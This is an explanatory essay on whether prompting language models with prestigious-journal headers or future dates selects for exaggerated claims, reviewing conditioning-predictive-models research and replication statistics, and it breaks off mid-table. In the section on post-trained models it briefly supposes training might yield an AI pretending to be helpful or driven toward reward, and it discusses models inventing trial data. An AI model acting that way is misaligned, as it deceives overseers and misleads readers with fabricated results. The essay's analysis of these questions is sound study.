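# Asking language models for top-journal papers and future breakthroughs: does the prompt select for striking claims?

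## What does it mean to ask a text predictor for a top-journal paper or a paper from the future?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network until its estimates closely fit an enormous collection of documents (web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers). One way to get useful work from the program is to give it the opening of a document that would be valuable if it existed, and let it write the rest. The opening could be the header of a *Nature* article, or of a paper dated ten years from now.

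Papers in leading journals tend to report more important work than the average web page does, so a good prediction of one ought to be more useful. But editors and referees at these journals reject most manuscripts, and they may favour novelty, positive results and confident claims. A program that accurately predicts the papers they accept may reproduce that preference along with the quality. Whether it does depends first on what it means to predict a paper.

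### Prediction and conditioning

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for every token that could follow, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. In training, it incurs a penalty of $-\log P$ for the token that actually comes next in the document, which is larger the lower the probability the model gave that token. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so the model learns to give a false sentence that people often write a higher probability than a true one that nobody writes.

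To generate text, the program draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The single-token probabilities multiply to give a probability for any whole document, and continuing a prompt then amounts to drawing from the documents that begin that way:

$$P(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening}) = \frac{P(\text{opening followed by rest})}{P(\text{opening})}$$

Asking a text predictor for a top-journal paper or a paper from the future is *conditioning*, which means restricting the predictor's output to documents that fit some given evidence. People usually do this with a prompt, but they can also train the model further on chosen documents. A *predictor* here is a model understood as estimating which text is likely to appear, given the text it has seen. Whether this is the right way to understand today's models is a separate question.

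### From forum posts to a research proposal

The idea that language models are predictors, which users steer by conditioning, took shape in 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts one influential contribution, by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Earlier writers had sorted hypothetical AIs into agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. In September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, Janus argued that a model like GPT fits none of these categories because it continues text, and in doing so simulates whatever characters and situations the text describes. Asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, an oracle would give its best answer, whereas an accurate predictor would produce whatever people tend to write when the subject comes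 up.

Other posts explored how to use a text predictor. *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning* explained how conditioning relates to prompting and to further training. Participants in these discussions also suggested labelling every scientific paper in the training data with its date and citation count, so that a user could ask for a paper with a future date and very many citations.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) developed the idea into a full proposal. They wanted to obtain research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, by conditioning a predictor on situations in which human researchers would have written it. For instance, a user might supply evidence that a researcher has started a project and have the model predict the outcome one year later. They insisted on human authors because a predictor that imitates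 other AI systems could reproduce those systems' flaws. Their argument does not involve leading journals, but a journal's name in a prompt is the same type of condition.

*PreScience* (2026) later turned a more modest version of this request into a benchmark. Its tasks include generating the title and abstract of a future paper from the earlier literature and, separately, predicting how many citations a paper will soon collect. It also chains the tasks together, adding generated papers to the literature and generating further papers from the result. A perfect forecast would resemble what scientists go on to publish, even if what they publish turns out to be wrong.

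### The ARC Technical Report

Hubinger and colleagues tried their method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, prompting it with only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that, unfortunately, no single solution exists, then made general remarks about defining goals and developing a framework. Hubinger and colleagues considered this a reasonable prediction, since a paper with that title written now would more likely discuss what a solution might involve than contain one. They then added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. This time the model wrote an introduction saying that the report "presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem".

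The added words changed the text's claims far more than its substance. Both continuations discuss only principles, and the second offers little more than an outline of a solution. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that, although they had elicited an article claiming to solve alignment, they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt to solve it.

This evidence is thin. They show only their first sample for each prompt, and the model had already been further trained on human ratings. *davinci*, an older model trained only on prediction, also seemed not to treat the bare title as the heading of a real solution, but its output was so repetitive that they could do little with it. They withdrew another example, which had a future date in the prompt, after they began to doubt that the effect was real.

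An invented example shows how such a prompt can make a correct solution more likely without making an announced solution more credible. Suppose that 1,000 documents could carry the bare title, of which 950 discuss what a solution would need, 49 announce a wrong solution, and one announces a correct one. A document drawn at random from these announces a solution 5 per cent of the time. If a cue rules out 900 of the discussions and nothing else, half of the remaining 100 documents announce a solution, and the chance of drawing the correct one rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. But only 1 in 50 of the announced solutions is correct, the same as before, so a reader who gets one has no more reason to believe it. The cue would raise that share only if it ruled out a larger fraction of the wrong announcements than of the correct ones, as the name of a careful research group might.

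### The camera

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the limit with an example from Christiano and colleagues. A camera films a diamond in a vault, and a predictor learns to forecast the camera's images. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens that shows the diamond still in place, the images stay the same, so the predictor's forecast is correct even though the diamond is gone.

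For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. People write things, some of their writing reaches the internet, and a developer's software collects it, filters it and cuts it into tokens. A user can only impose what Hubinger and colleagues call an *observation conditional*, a condition on what a text shows or claims rather than on what is true in the world. For example, a user can condition on "A paper reports that the drug works", but can condition on "The drug works" only so far as some observable text implies it.

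Such a condition still carries information about events before the text. If someone is going to find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, Hubinger and colleagues point out, the treasure is very probably there already. In the same way, the header of a leading journal is evidence about the study underneath, including its size, who ran it and how it came out. (They offer this inference from text back to its causes as a way of thinking about predictors. In the comments on the forum version, Hubinger and colleagues told a sceptical reader that they do not expect a model literally to work like that inside.)

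The header can carry that information because journals' acceptance decisions are part of the camera, the process that turns events in the world into training data. Hubinger and colleagues do not draw this consequence, but it follows from their picture. Whether and how an experiment reaches the training data depends on whether the researchers write it up, which journal they choose, and what the editors and referees decide. A predictor that models how *Nature* papers come to exist therefore has to model, at least roughly, the chance that *Nature* publishes a study with a given result (the selection function). Null results, meaning outcomes that show no clear effect, often go unpublished, and then the camera does not record them. A good predictor may infer that these results exist, but it should still leave them out when asked for a *Nature* paper.

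A more precise cue does not remove this difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues note that a user would rather condition on an article appearing at nytimes.com than on the words "New York Times". Journals raise the same problem, because the word "Nature" at the top of a page also occurs in parodies, classroom exercises and rejected drafts. Developers could narrow the possibilities by labelling training documents with their true source and date, but a label is still only an observation, and someone could fake it or get it wrong. Good labels would reduce parodies and bring the output closer to what the journal prints, which would still reflect the journal's preferences.

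### Invented results and exaggerated ones

Suppose someone gives a text predictor the header of a leading medical journal and the title of a drug trial that nobody has run. The continuation reports 2,400 patients and a 31 per cent fall in deaths.

No patients took part, so the number is an invention in the literal sense. *Fabrication* means data, results or references presented as real that no study produced, and the passage becomes exactly that once somebody passes it on as a report. This holds for any new result from a bare predictor, however accurate the predictor is. (A model that can operate software and run an experiment is in another position, but then the result comes from the experiment. And if the trial already exists, the model may simply reproduce the published figure from its training data.)

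An invented number can still be a good forecast. A predictor trained on most of the pharmacology literature might come close to what a real trial would find, and a reader who treats the 31 per cent as an informed guess could learn something from it. So the useful question is whether the passage matches the results a real study would get.

An accurate prediction of this journal's papers matches the trials the journal chose to print, which may not be representative of all the trials people ran. If the editors prefer large effects, the most accurate continuation will contain a larger effect than anyone setting up the trial should expect. As a claim about the drug, the 31 per cent is then an *overstatement*, meaning that it is stronger, broader or more certain than the evidence supports. The fault would lie in the request, because a more skilful predictor would reproduce the bias toward large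 effects more exactly.

Fabrication and overstatement can occur separately. Researchers can overstate genuine data, and a wholly fabricated paper can draw modest conclusions that its invented data fully support. A reader can detect fabrication by searching for the trial, its registration or its references. Detecting overstatement requires comparing the claim with the evidence, or with real studies of the same question if the evidence is invented.

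### Base models and the models people use

The account so far fits a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. The assistants in general use in 2026, such as Claude and ChatGPT, are *post-trained models*, which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions, satisfy raters or complete tasks. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and training uses a reward based on those ratings to make higher-reward outputs more likely.

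Hubinger and colleagues ask whether the result is still a predictor, now with a built-in condition such as "the following text is helpful". They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and judge it plausible but uncertain. In its favour they cite a mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues. Suppose training maximises the reward $r$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model's distribution $\pi_0$. The best attainable distribution is then

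$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

which has the form of a Bayesian update: the base model supplies the prior probability and the reward plays the part of evidence. Take a prompt with two possible continuations, to which the base model gives 90 and 10 per cent, and let the less likely one earn one unit more reward. With $\beta = 1$ its probability rises to about 23 per cent, and with $\beta = 0.25$ to about 86 per cent. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the reward overrides the base model entirely.

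Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which training could turn the model into something other than a predictor, contrary to the hypothesis. A base model contains machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and reward training on a narrow task might keep that machinery as the model's own way of acting while discarding the rest. Or the required condition might be so complicated that it is simpler for a network to encode a drive towards reward and work out in each case what earns it. Even if the hypothesis holds, nobody can tell which condition the training has installed, because "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" fit the same ratings.

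A more recent account, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), keeps much of the view that a language model is a text predictor. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates. *Persona selection model*, a plain-language summary from Claude's developer, Anthropic, adds that developers do train models to be conversational and to have a good character, but that human-like behaviour seems to be the default. It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour this account explains, and *The persona selection model* leaves open whether something outside the Assistant character might also act with aims of its own. *Two problems with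 ‘Simulators’ as a frame* objects to the vocabulary, and recommends dropping talk of simulation and asking directly what the model would predict for the next token.

The dispute matters in practice to someone who wants a top-journal paper. A base model treats a journal header as evidence about which document it is completing, whereas an assistant treats "write this up for *Nature*" as an instruction. Its response may depend on what a helpful assistant does with such instructions, including whether it makes up data or declines to. Formatting the prompt as a bare document may not remove the assistant's influence. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* describes an experiment from the persona work that, on one interpretation, shows Claude's persona steering a completion towards the outcome it prefers even outside the Assistant's turn. If that interpretation is right, a 2026 model given a journal header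 produces some mixture of what the journal would print and what the assistant tends to write, and only tests on the models themselves can establish the proportions.

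## How do findings in prestigious journals differ from other findings?

The effect of a *venue cue* (words or metadata that identify where a paper was published) depends partly on how a journal's papers differ from others. Researchers have studied these differences for reasons unrelated to language models.

Researchers who compare journals usually rank them by impact factor, roughly the average number of citations a year that a journal's recent articles receive. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) lists five-year impact factors for 2016 of 44 for *Nature* and 38 for *Science*, compared with 6 to 10 for two top economics journals and 3 to 6 for three top psychology journals. The measure is crude because a few heavily cited articles can dominate the average. But it closely matches scientists' sense of which journals are prestigious,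 and a prompt with "Nature" at the top appeals to that sense.

Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, reviewed eight lines of evidence on whether higher-ranked journals publish sounder work. He concluded that the most prestigious journals, which accept fewer than 10 per cent of submissions, do not select the most reliable ones. On his most cautious reading, reliability is unrelated to the journal, and in some fields it may fall as rank rises. A *Corrigendum* (2018) fixed several slips, including a sentence that gave the acceptance rate as a rejection rate, but did not change the conclusions. The review is short, and Brembs is a committed critic who argues in *Reliable novelty* (2019) for replacing journals altogether, so the studies behind it need to be weighed individually.

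### Novelty and surprise

Leading journals publish very few *replications*, studies that test an earlier finding with new data. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a count of the 100 journals with the highest five-year impact factors, in which replications made up 1 per cent of studies. Replications have also been scarce outside the top journals, making up 1 per cent of 1,046 papers in clinical and counselling psychology from 1967 to 1970. The share depends heavily on how replication is defined. In three 1993 issues of one psychology journal, 33 of 42 papers counted as replications when the definition included "conceptual" replications, which test an old idea in a new way.

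Editors at higher-ranked journals may still give more weight to novelty, but no more to rigour. Brembs suggests this as an after-the-fact explanation and does not test it.

A surprising result needs stronger evidence than an expected one because earlier knowledge made it unlikely. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated studies from three leading psychology journals and reported in 2015 that more surprising effects replicated less often. This is a correlation within one field, and the project did not compare leading journals with less prestigious ones.

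Citations indirectly measure how interesting other scientists find a result. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared the citations of 80 papers from three replication projects, one covering psychology, one economics, and one social-science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The estimated gap was widest for *Nature* and *Science*, but it did not differ significantly between the three projects.

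Serra-Garcia and Gneezy propose that editors and referees accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. Before the replications began, researchers in the same fields bet on the outcomes and predicted them well, so the original referees could presumably also have doubted the findings that failed to replicate. The proposal is plausible, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that they could not test whether journals accepted the papers because the findings were interesting.

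Other work on citations is less discouraging. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the published failure reduced their citations by an average of 14 per cent over 14 years. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had found no significant change in citations after a failed replication, and only 12 per cent of the later citations they examined acknowledged the failure. None of these results makes a high citation count a sign of reliability, which weakens the forum proposal to label training documents with citation counts and then ask for a very high one.

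### The share of positive results

The largest recent body of evidence on published findings comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme of 865 researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018 (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026).

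Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report SCORE's replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. For 200 of the papers, they extracted every claim that met their criteria, whether or not the result was positive. Of these 3,066 claims, 2,747 (89.6 per cent) were statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce data at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. In the Open Science Collaboration's psychology sample, 97 per cent of the original studies had statistically significant results.

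These shares are too high for an unfiltered record. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect would support only 80 per cent of them. Null results must therefore go missing, because researchers do not submit them, journals reject them, or analysts try different analyses until one gives a positive result.

It is much less clear that null results are rarer in top journals than in others. SCORE's journals were all fairly prominent, and neither project included obscure journals for comparison. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* states that papers with novel, statistically significant effects are more likely to appear in high-impact journals, but it is summarising earlier literature and gives no figure. A predictor should expect a positive result under a *Science* header, and probably under most other journal headers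 too.

### The size of effects

At least one analysis has directly compared effect sizes by journal rank. Munafò and colleagues (2009), whose analysis is reproduced in Brembs's review, collected 81 studies that each tested whether a particular gene is linked to a psychiatric trait. They divided each study's effect by the pooled effect from a *meta-analysis*, which statistically combines all the studies on a question, and took the logarithm, so a score above zero means an overestimate. Studies in journals with higher impact factors tended to have higher scores and smaller samples.

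One would expect this pattern if journals chose small studies for their striking estimates. Estimates from small samples vary widely, and the largest ones tend to exceed the true value (the *winner's curse*). The correlation doesn't establish that editors did the choosing, since authors also decide where to send their most dramatic results, but who did it makes no difference for prediction.

Replication projects measure inflation more directly, by repeating a study with a larger sample. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments that the two journals had published between 2010 and 2015. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), they took one main finding from every eligible paper. They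 had the original materials for all but one study, and their samples were on average about five times larger than the originals.

Thirteen of the 21 experiments (62 per cent) gave a significant effect in the original direction, and the average effect was about half the original size. Camerer and colleagues attribute this to a mixture of false findings and exaggerated true ones. They estimate that about 67 per cent of the original findings were true and that the true effects were 71 per cent as large as first reported. If the false findings have an effect of zero, the expected average is 0.67 × 0.71, or about 48 per cent of the original size, which is close to the observed half.

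Three other projects used the same basic test of whether a repeated study found a significant effect in the original direction. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), an earlier project by Camerer and several of the same colleagues, repeated experiments from two top economics journals. Nosek, Pfeiffer and colleagues repeated online experiments from *PNAS*, another prominent general-science journal. SCORE covered a much wider range of research.

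| Original findings | Number repeated | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Social-science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*, 2010–2015 (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 | 62% |
| Experiments in two top economics journals, 2011–2014 (*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*) | 18 | 61% |
| Online experiments in *PNAS*, 2015–2018 (Nosek and colleagues) | 26 | 54% |
| Papers in 54 social and behavioural science journals, 2009–2018 (Tyner and colleagues) | 164 | 49% |

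The differences in the table are too uncertain to rank journals by. The *Nature* and *Science* figure comes from only 21 experiments, so its standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 41 to 79 per cent, which includes SCORE's result. The projects also chose their studies differently. Nosek and colleagues mostly repeated the experiments that a betting market rated most and least likely to succeed (83 per cent of those rated most likely replicated, against 33 per cent of those rated least likely). The table does count against the idea that findings in the most famous journals are unusually reliable or unusually unreliable.

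Shrinking effects are just as widespread. In SCORE the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so for a typical finding that share fell from about 6 per cent to about 1 per cent. Tyner and colleagues note that some decline was inevitable because they repeated only positive results. Small samples explain little of the decline, because the median replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

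A failed replication does not prove the original finding false. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for success, and the replication rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent depending on the criterion. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, used simulations modelled on the SCORE data to show that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. When he combined each pair using methods that correct for bias in the original, he could rule out a zero effect in 59 to 81 per cent of cases, but the combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. On this analysis, original findings are more often exaggerated than false, though both occur.

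SCORE did not test whether journal rank predicts replication. Tyner and colleagues say only that their choice of fairly prominent journals could have raised or lowered the replication rate. A related SCORE analysis, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* by Abatayo and colleagues, found that measures of repeatability were only weakly correlated with other potential signs of credibility (median 0.08 in absolute value).

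The most recent evidence on journal rank comes from Villaseñor and Nax's *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (2026). Across 31 replication projects, they found no robust association between replication rates and journal impact. But they compared whole projects, which differ in many other ways, so they could have missed an effect of rank on individual papers.

### Confident wording

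There is less evidence about language than about effect sizes. Brembs argues that rewarding novelty encourages authors to make their work look newer than it is, for example by using the word "novel" more often or leaving out references to earlier work. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite a recent book on scientific hype, which argues that competition for grants and publications favours showy findings over workmanlike ones. Both are arguments about incentives, not measurements of how much more promotional a *Nature* abstract is than one from a specialist journal.

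A paper can also overstate its certainty without using promotional language. In another part of SCORE, Aczel and colleagues had at least five independent analysts reanalyse the data from each of 100 papers, with each analyst choosing a reasonable way to answer the original question. According to the Center for Open Science, 34 per cent of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin. A larger share, 74 per cent, reached the same broad conclusion, while 24 per cent found no effect or an inconclusive one and 2 per cent found the opposite.

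The original papers had typically reported one analysis, so readers could not see how much the answer depended on the choice of analysis. A predictor could learn this kind of overstatement just from the ordinary form of a research paper. Because the sample was not sorted by prestige, it cannot show whether the problem is worse in leading journals.

### Methods and statistical power

Much of Brembs's case rests on the quality of methods. One measure of that quality is *statistical power*, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Low power makes positive findings less trustworthy. Brembs cites two large analyses of power, which disagree. He and two colleagues plotted the power of 650 neuroscience studies against journal impact factor and saw no relationship. Szucs and Ioannidis, who examined cognitive neuroscience and psychology, found lower power in higher-ranked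 journals.

In laboratory biology, crystallographers can score a computer model of a molecule by how far its atomic distances and angles differ from known values. On this measure, which adjusts for the difficulty of the molecule, *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and two other leading journals published significantly worse structures than average. In 2,671 papers on animal models of disease, Macleod and colleagues found that authors in higher-ranked journals were less likely to report assigning animals to groups at random, though they may simply have described their methods less fully. The study found no such relationship for blinding, where the person who assesses an animal does not know which treatment it received.

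Some of the remaining evidence is fairly weak. Gene lists in higher-ranked journals more often contain names that Excel has turned into dates, but the researchers who counted these errors suggest this may be because such journals publish longer lists. In another comparison, the more prestigious journal showed more signs of selective analysis, but only two psychology journals were compared. An analysis of 18 journals by Szucs and Ioannidis is more informative. Errors that changed whether a result counted as significant were more common in higher-ranked journals, and they mostly turned non-significant results into significant ones.

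However, Brembs also reports that higher-ranked journals contain fewer duplicated images, a common sign of careless or dishonest figures. He treats this as a lone exception and states that no study shows the top journals publishing the soundest experiments. Yet his review includes two medical studies in which higher-ranked journals met more of the standard criteria for good evidence (two others found no relationship). The evidence therefore supports his cautious conclusion, that rank is a poor guide to reliability, better than it supports the claim that reliability generally declines towards the top.

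### Why retractions are a poor measure

Fang and Casadevall found in 2011 that the most prestigious journals retracted the most papers, and their later work with Steen attributed most retractions to misconduct. A higher number of retractions doesn't by itself show that a journal's findings are less reliable, because a paper is retracted only if somebody notices a problem and somebody else acts on it, and both are more likely when many people read the paper.

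Suppose two journals each publish 1,000 papers, and 10 in each journal are seriously flawed. Readers expose six of the flawed papers in the famous journal and one in the obscure journal. If the exposed papers are retracted, the famous journal has six times the retraction rate of the obscure one, even though the two are equally reliable.

Brembs doubts that closer reading explains much of the difference. He reasons that more readers should also bring more citations, yet journal rank accounts for only about 20 per cent of the variation in citations and nearly 80 per cent of the variation in retractions. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because retraction rates are calculated for whole journals, and averages over many papers tend to correlate more strongly with rank than figures for single papers, such as citation counts. Brembs himself sets retractions aside because they affect only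 about 0.05 per cent of the literature, or one paper in 2,000, and reveal little about the rest.

Striking claims can get into a prestigious journal and then fail under scrutiny, as two reports of room-temperature superconductivity did. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, and known materials do so only when very cold or under enormous pressure. In 2020 *Nature* published a report of superconductivity at about 15 °C, at a pressure found deep inside the Earth. Other physicists questioned the data processing, and the journal retracted the paper in 2022. In March 2023 it published a second claim from the same laboratory, at 21 °C and a far lower pressure, which it retracted that November.

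Two papers are too few to establish an error rate, and few claims in physics have attracted so many hostile readers so quickly. The episode also matters for text prediction because an announcement and its retraction are separate documents, so a model that continues a 2020 *Nature* header is predicting the announcement.

### Where prestige goes with better evidence

The strongest case for leading journals comes from clinical medicine. So many researchers want to publish in these journals that they can insist on large samples, registered plans and independent checks. In *Study results from journals with a higher impact factor*, Heidenreich, Eisemann and colleagues (2023) examined 2,459 results of randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. They took the results from 446 meta-analyses by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and used each pooled estimate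 as a stand-in for the true effect. They then measured how far each trial's result lay from the pooled estimate, relative to the average distance in the same meta-analysis.

Heidenreich and colleagues found that trials in higher-impact journals came closer to the truth, but the advantage was small. The distance fell by 0.026 for each unit of impact factor, where one unit equalled about four ordinary impact-factor points in 2018. On their straight-line fit, a trial in a journal with an impact factor of 40 would land closer than one in a journal with a factor of 4 by roughly a quarter of the average distance. Adding the impact factor to their model explained less than 4 per cent more of the variation, and they call it an impractical guide to accuracy.

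Their measure also ignores the direction of errors, so it cannot show whether the remaining errors in leading journals tend towards exaggeration. Heidenreich and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests some do, since trials in the highest-impact journals gave more favourable results for new treatments than trials elsewhere, although the difference disappeared among large trials. The two findings are compatible if top medical journals publish accurate large trials along with some small ones chosen for impressive results. The Cochrane sample is also limited to questions that several trials had already addressed, which is not true of a new finding. Reviewers had rated the evidence on these questions moderate or high in quality, a standard that only about one meta-analysis in ten met in a preliminary check.

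Other medical evidence is mixed. In a sample of musculoskeletal research, *Which clinical research questions are the most important?* found a moderate association between a higher impact factor and a lower risk of bias. *Drug repurposing for Alzheimer’s disease from 2012–2022* found that studies that checked their predictions appeared in journals with almost the same average impact factor as studies that did not (6.2 and 6.3). The best-known clinical findings often have no eligible replication to compare them with. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) looked for replications of 89 studies with more than 2,000 citations each, all from high-impact medical journals, and found eligible ones for only 24.

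Journals can also improve. In SCORE's sample from 2009 to 2018, data were available for 24 per cent of 600 papers. When authors had shared both data and code, other researchers could approximately reproduce the results of 91 per cent of the papers they tested, compared with 38 per cent when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Many journals have since tightened their rules.

Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe checks on 64 articles published in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, in 2024 and 2025. Using the final datasets, the checkers fully reproduced 58 per cent of the articles and could not reproduce 9 per cent. Using the raw data, they fully reproduced only 28 per cent. Reproducing a result confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the finding would hold in new data.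 Such checks do make some kinds of error harder to hide, so a prompt that asks for a 2025 paper from the journal may point to different research practices than one that asks for a 2012 paper.

### What a good predictor should expect

Given all of this evidence and the header of a social-science experiment in *Science*, a predictor should predict with near certainty that the paper will report a positive result. It should also predict that the reported effect will be about twice what a large, careful replication would find, and that such a replication would have a 50 to 65 per cent chance of succeeding.

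A language model might do better than that once it knows the details of the experiment. The betting market in Camerer and colleagues' project correctly predicted 18 of 21 outcomes, and the best human forecasts in SCORE were right 76 to 78 per cent of the time. Clues to whether a finding will replicate evidently exist, but they may be hard to extract, since three automated systems built for SCORE were not consistently effective.

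The predictor should still give the large effect when asked to continue the *Science* article, and would give the smaller number only if it were predicting the replication. The predictions for an article and its replication should be closer together for a large drug trial in a leading medical journal, and further apart for a small trial with a dramatic result.

Removing *Science* from a prompt, or replacing it with a less famous journal, would probably lead to a less ambitious paper, but there is currently little evidence that the paper would be more reliable. Missing null results and inflated effects are common well beyond the top journals, and only scattered studies, mostly in psychiatric genetics, psychology and laboratory biology, suggest that these problems are worse in prestigious journals.

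## When does selection for publication make a claim less reliable?

A journal that rejects most submissions can publish papers that are less reliable, equally reliable or more reliable than the ones it received, depending on what it selects for. Elementary probability is enough to state this dependence exactly.

### The selection function

Let $q$ be a question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and let $P(y \mid q)$ be the probability that a study of it gives the result $y$. The selection function $s_v(y)$ is the chance that a study with this result ends up in venue $v$. The results on this question that appear in the venue then follow the distribution

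$$P(y \mid q, v) = \frac{P(y \mid q)\, s_v(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid q)\, s_v(y')}$$

The numerator multiplies each result's probability by its chance of being selected, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. An accurate predictor given the question and a venue cue draws its result from this distribution. Someone planning the study would want $P(y \mid q)$ instead.

If a journal picks 5 per cent of its submissions by lottery, its selection function is flat and the constant cancels out of the formula. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, point out that multiplying every publication probability by the same number changes nothing. So a low acceptance rate doesn't by itself make published claims less reliable. It isn't evidence of quality either, and Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli (2008), in *Why Current Publication Practices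 May Distort Science*, criticise *Nature* and *Science* for presenting their low rates as a sign of rigour. Distortion begins when the chance of acceptance rises with how large, certain or novel the result is.

Andrews and Kasy found a way to measure that slope from replications. Without selection, an original study and an exact replication are two draws from the same distribution, so a large original result followed by a small one should be as common as the reverse. If selection acts only on the original, any imbalance between the two kinds of pair measures how much more likely large results were to be published. They estimate that in experimental economics and psychology, statistically significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as others. In research on minimum wages, findings of significant job losses were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant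 results. In studies of mass deworming, insignificant results seemed more likely to be published, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no selection at all. All these estimates reflect the choices of both editors and authors.

If significant results are 30 times as likely to be published as null ones, a treatment that does nothing can look fairly well supported. Of 100 studies of it, about five will be significant by chance. If all five are published along with one in 30 of the other 95, readers see five positive studies and about three null ones, so 61 per cent of the published studies report an effect that does not exist.

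The gap left by missing results is visible across medicine. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) plot more than a million published estimates, each divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance error). Values between −2 and 2, which are mostly not significant, are conspicuously rare. They also collected 732 such values from preliminary analyses in 51 articles, before the researchers had discarded any results for lack of significance. Among these, small values were the most common.

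### Fixed and open questions

A user can ask for the *Nature* paper on whether vitamin D prevents colds, or simply for a *Nature* paper. In the first case the question is fixed and selection can act only on the result (and on the design of the study behind it). In the second the predictor has to choose a question too, and it draws the two together:

$$P(q, y \mid v) \propto P(q)\, P(y \mid q)\, s_v(q, y)$$

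The selection function now also depends on the question, as Andrews and Kasy allow when they let journals treat topics differently. Editors who like unexpected answers will shift the predictor towards questions on which a positive answer would be unexpected. That preference can be reasonable. Kasy (2021) argues that a journal should give some weight to surprising findings if it wants its readers to learn as much as possible, but might favour unsurprising ones if it is unsure of the quality of its studies and wants to avoid publishing errors.

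The difference matters because selecting a single study for its result cannot make that result less credible. If a journal looks only at the result, its acceptance gives readers no further evidence about whether the hypothesis is true. A positive trial in *Nature* is as good evidence as an identical unpublished one, though readers see positive trials more often. Favouring unlikely hypotheses, however, can make published positive results less reliable, and counting shows by how much.

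### Surprising hypotheses and strict tests

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of claimed positive findings that are true. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) imagines testing 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work. With 80 per cent power, the tests detect 80 of the working drugs. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, they also give a positive result for 45 of the 900 useless ones. Of the 125 positive results, 80 are true, so the PPV is 64 per cent.

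Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, had built a famous argument on the general formula:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}$$

Here $R$ is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, $1-\beta$ is the power, and $\alpha$ is the chance that a false hypothesis passes. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that this is simpler in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, which is 16 for an ordinary test. In Colquhoun's example, the odds go from 1:9 to 16:9.

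Now suppose a journal prefers surprising hypotheses, of which only 20 in 1,000 are true. The same tests give 16 true positives and 49 false ones, so only 25 per cent of the positive findings are true. But a leading journal might also require better evidence, such as 95 per cent power and a 0.5 per cent significance threshold. A positive result would then multiply the odds that a hypothesis is true by 190, and about 80 per cent of the positive findings would be true.

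| Hypotheses and tests | True positives | False positives | PPV | PPV if bias turns 10% of negatives positive |
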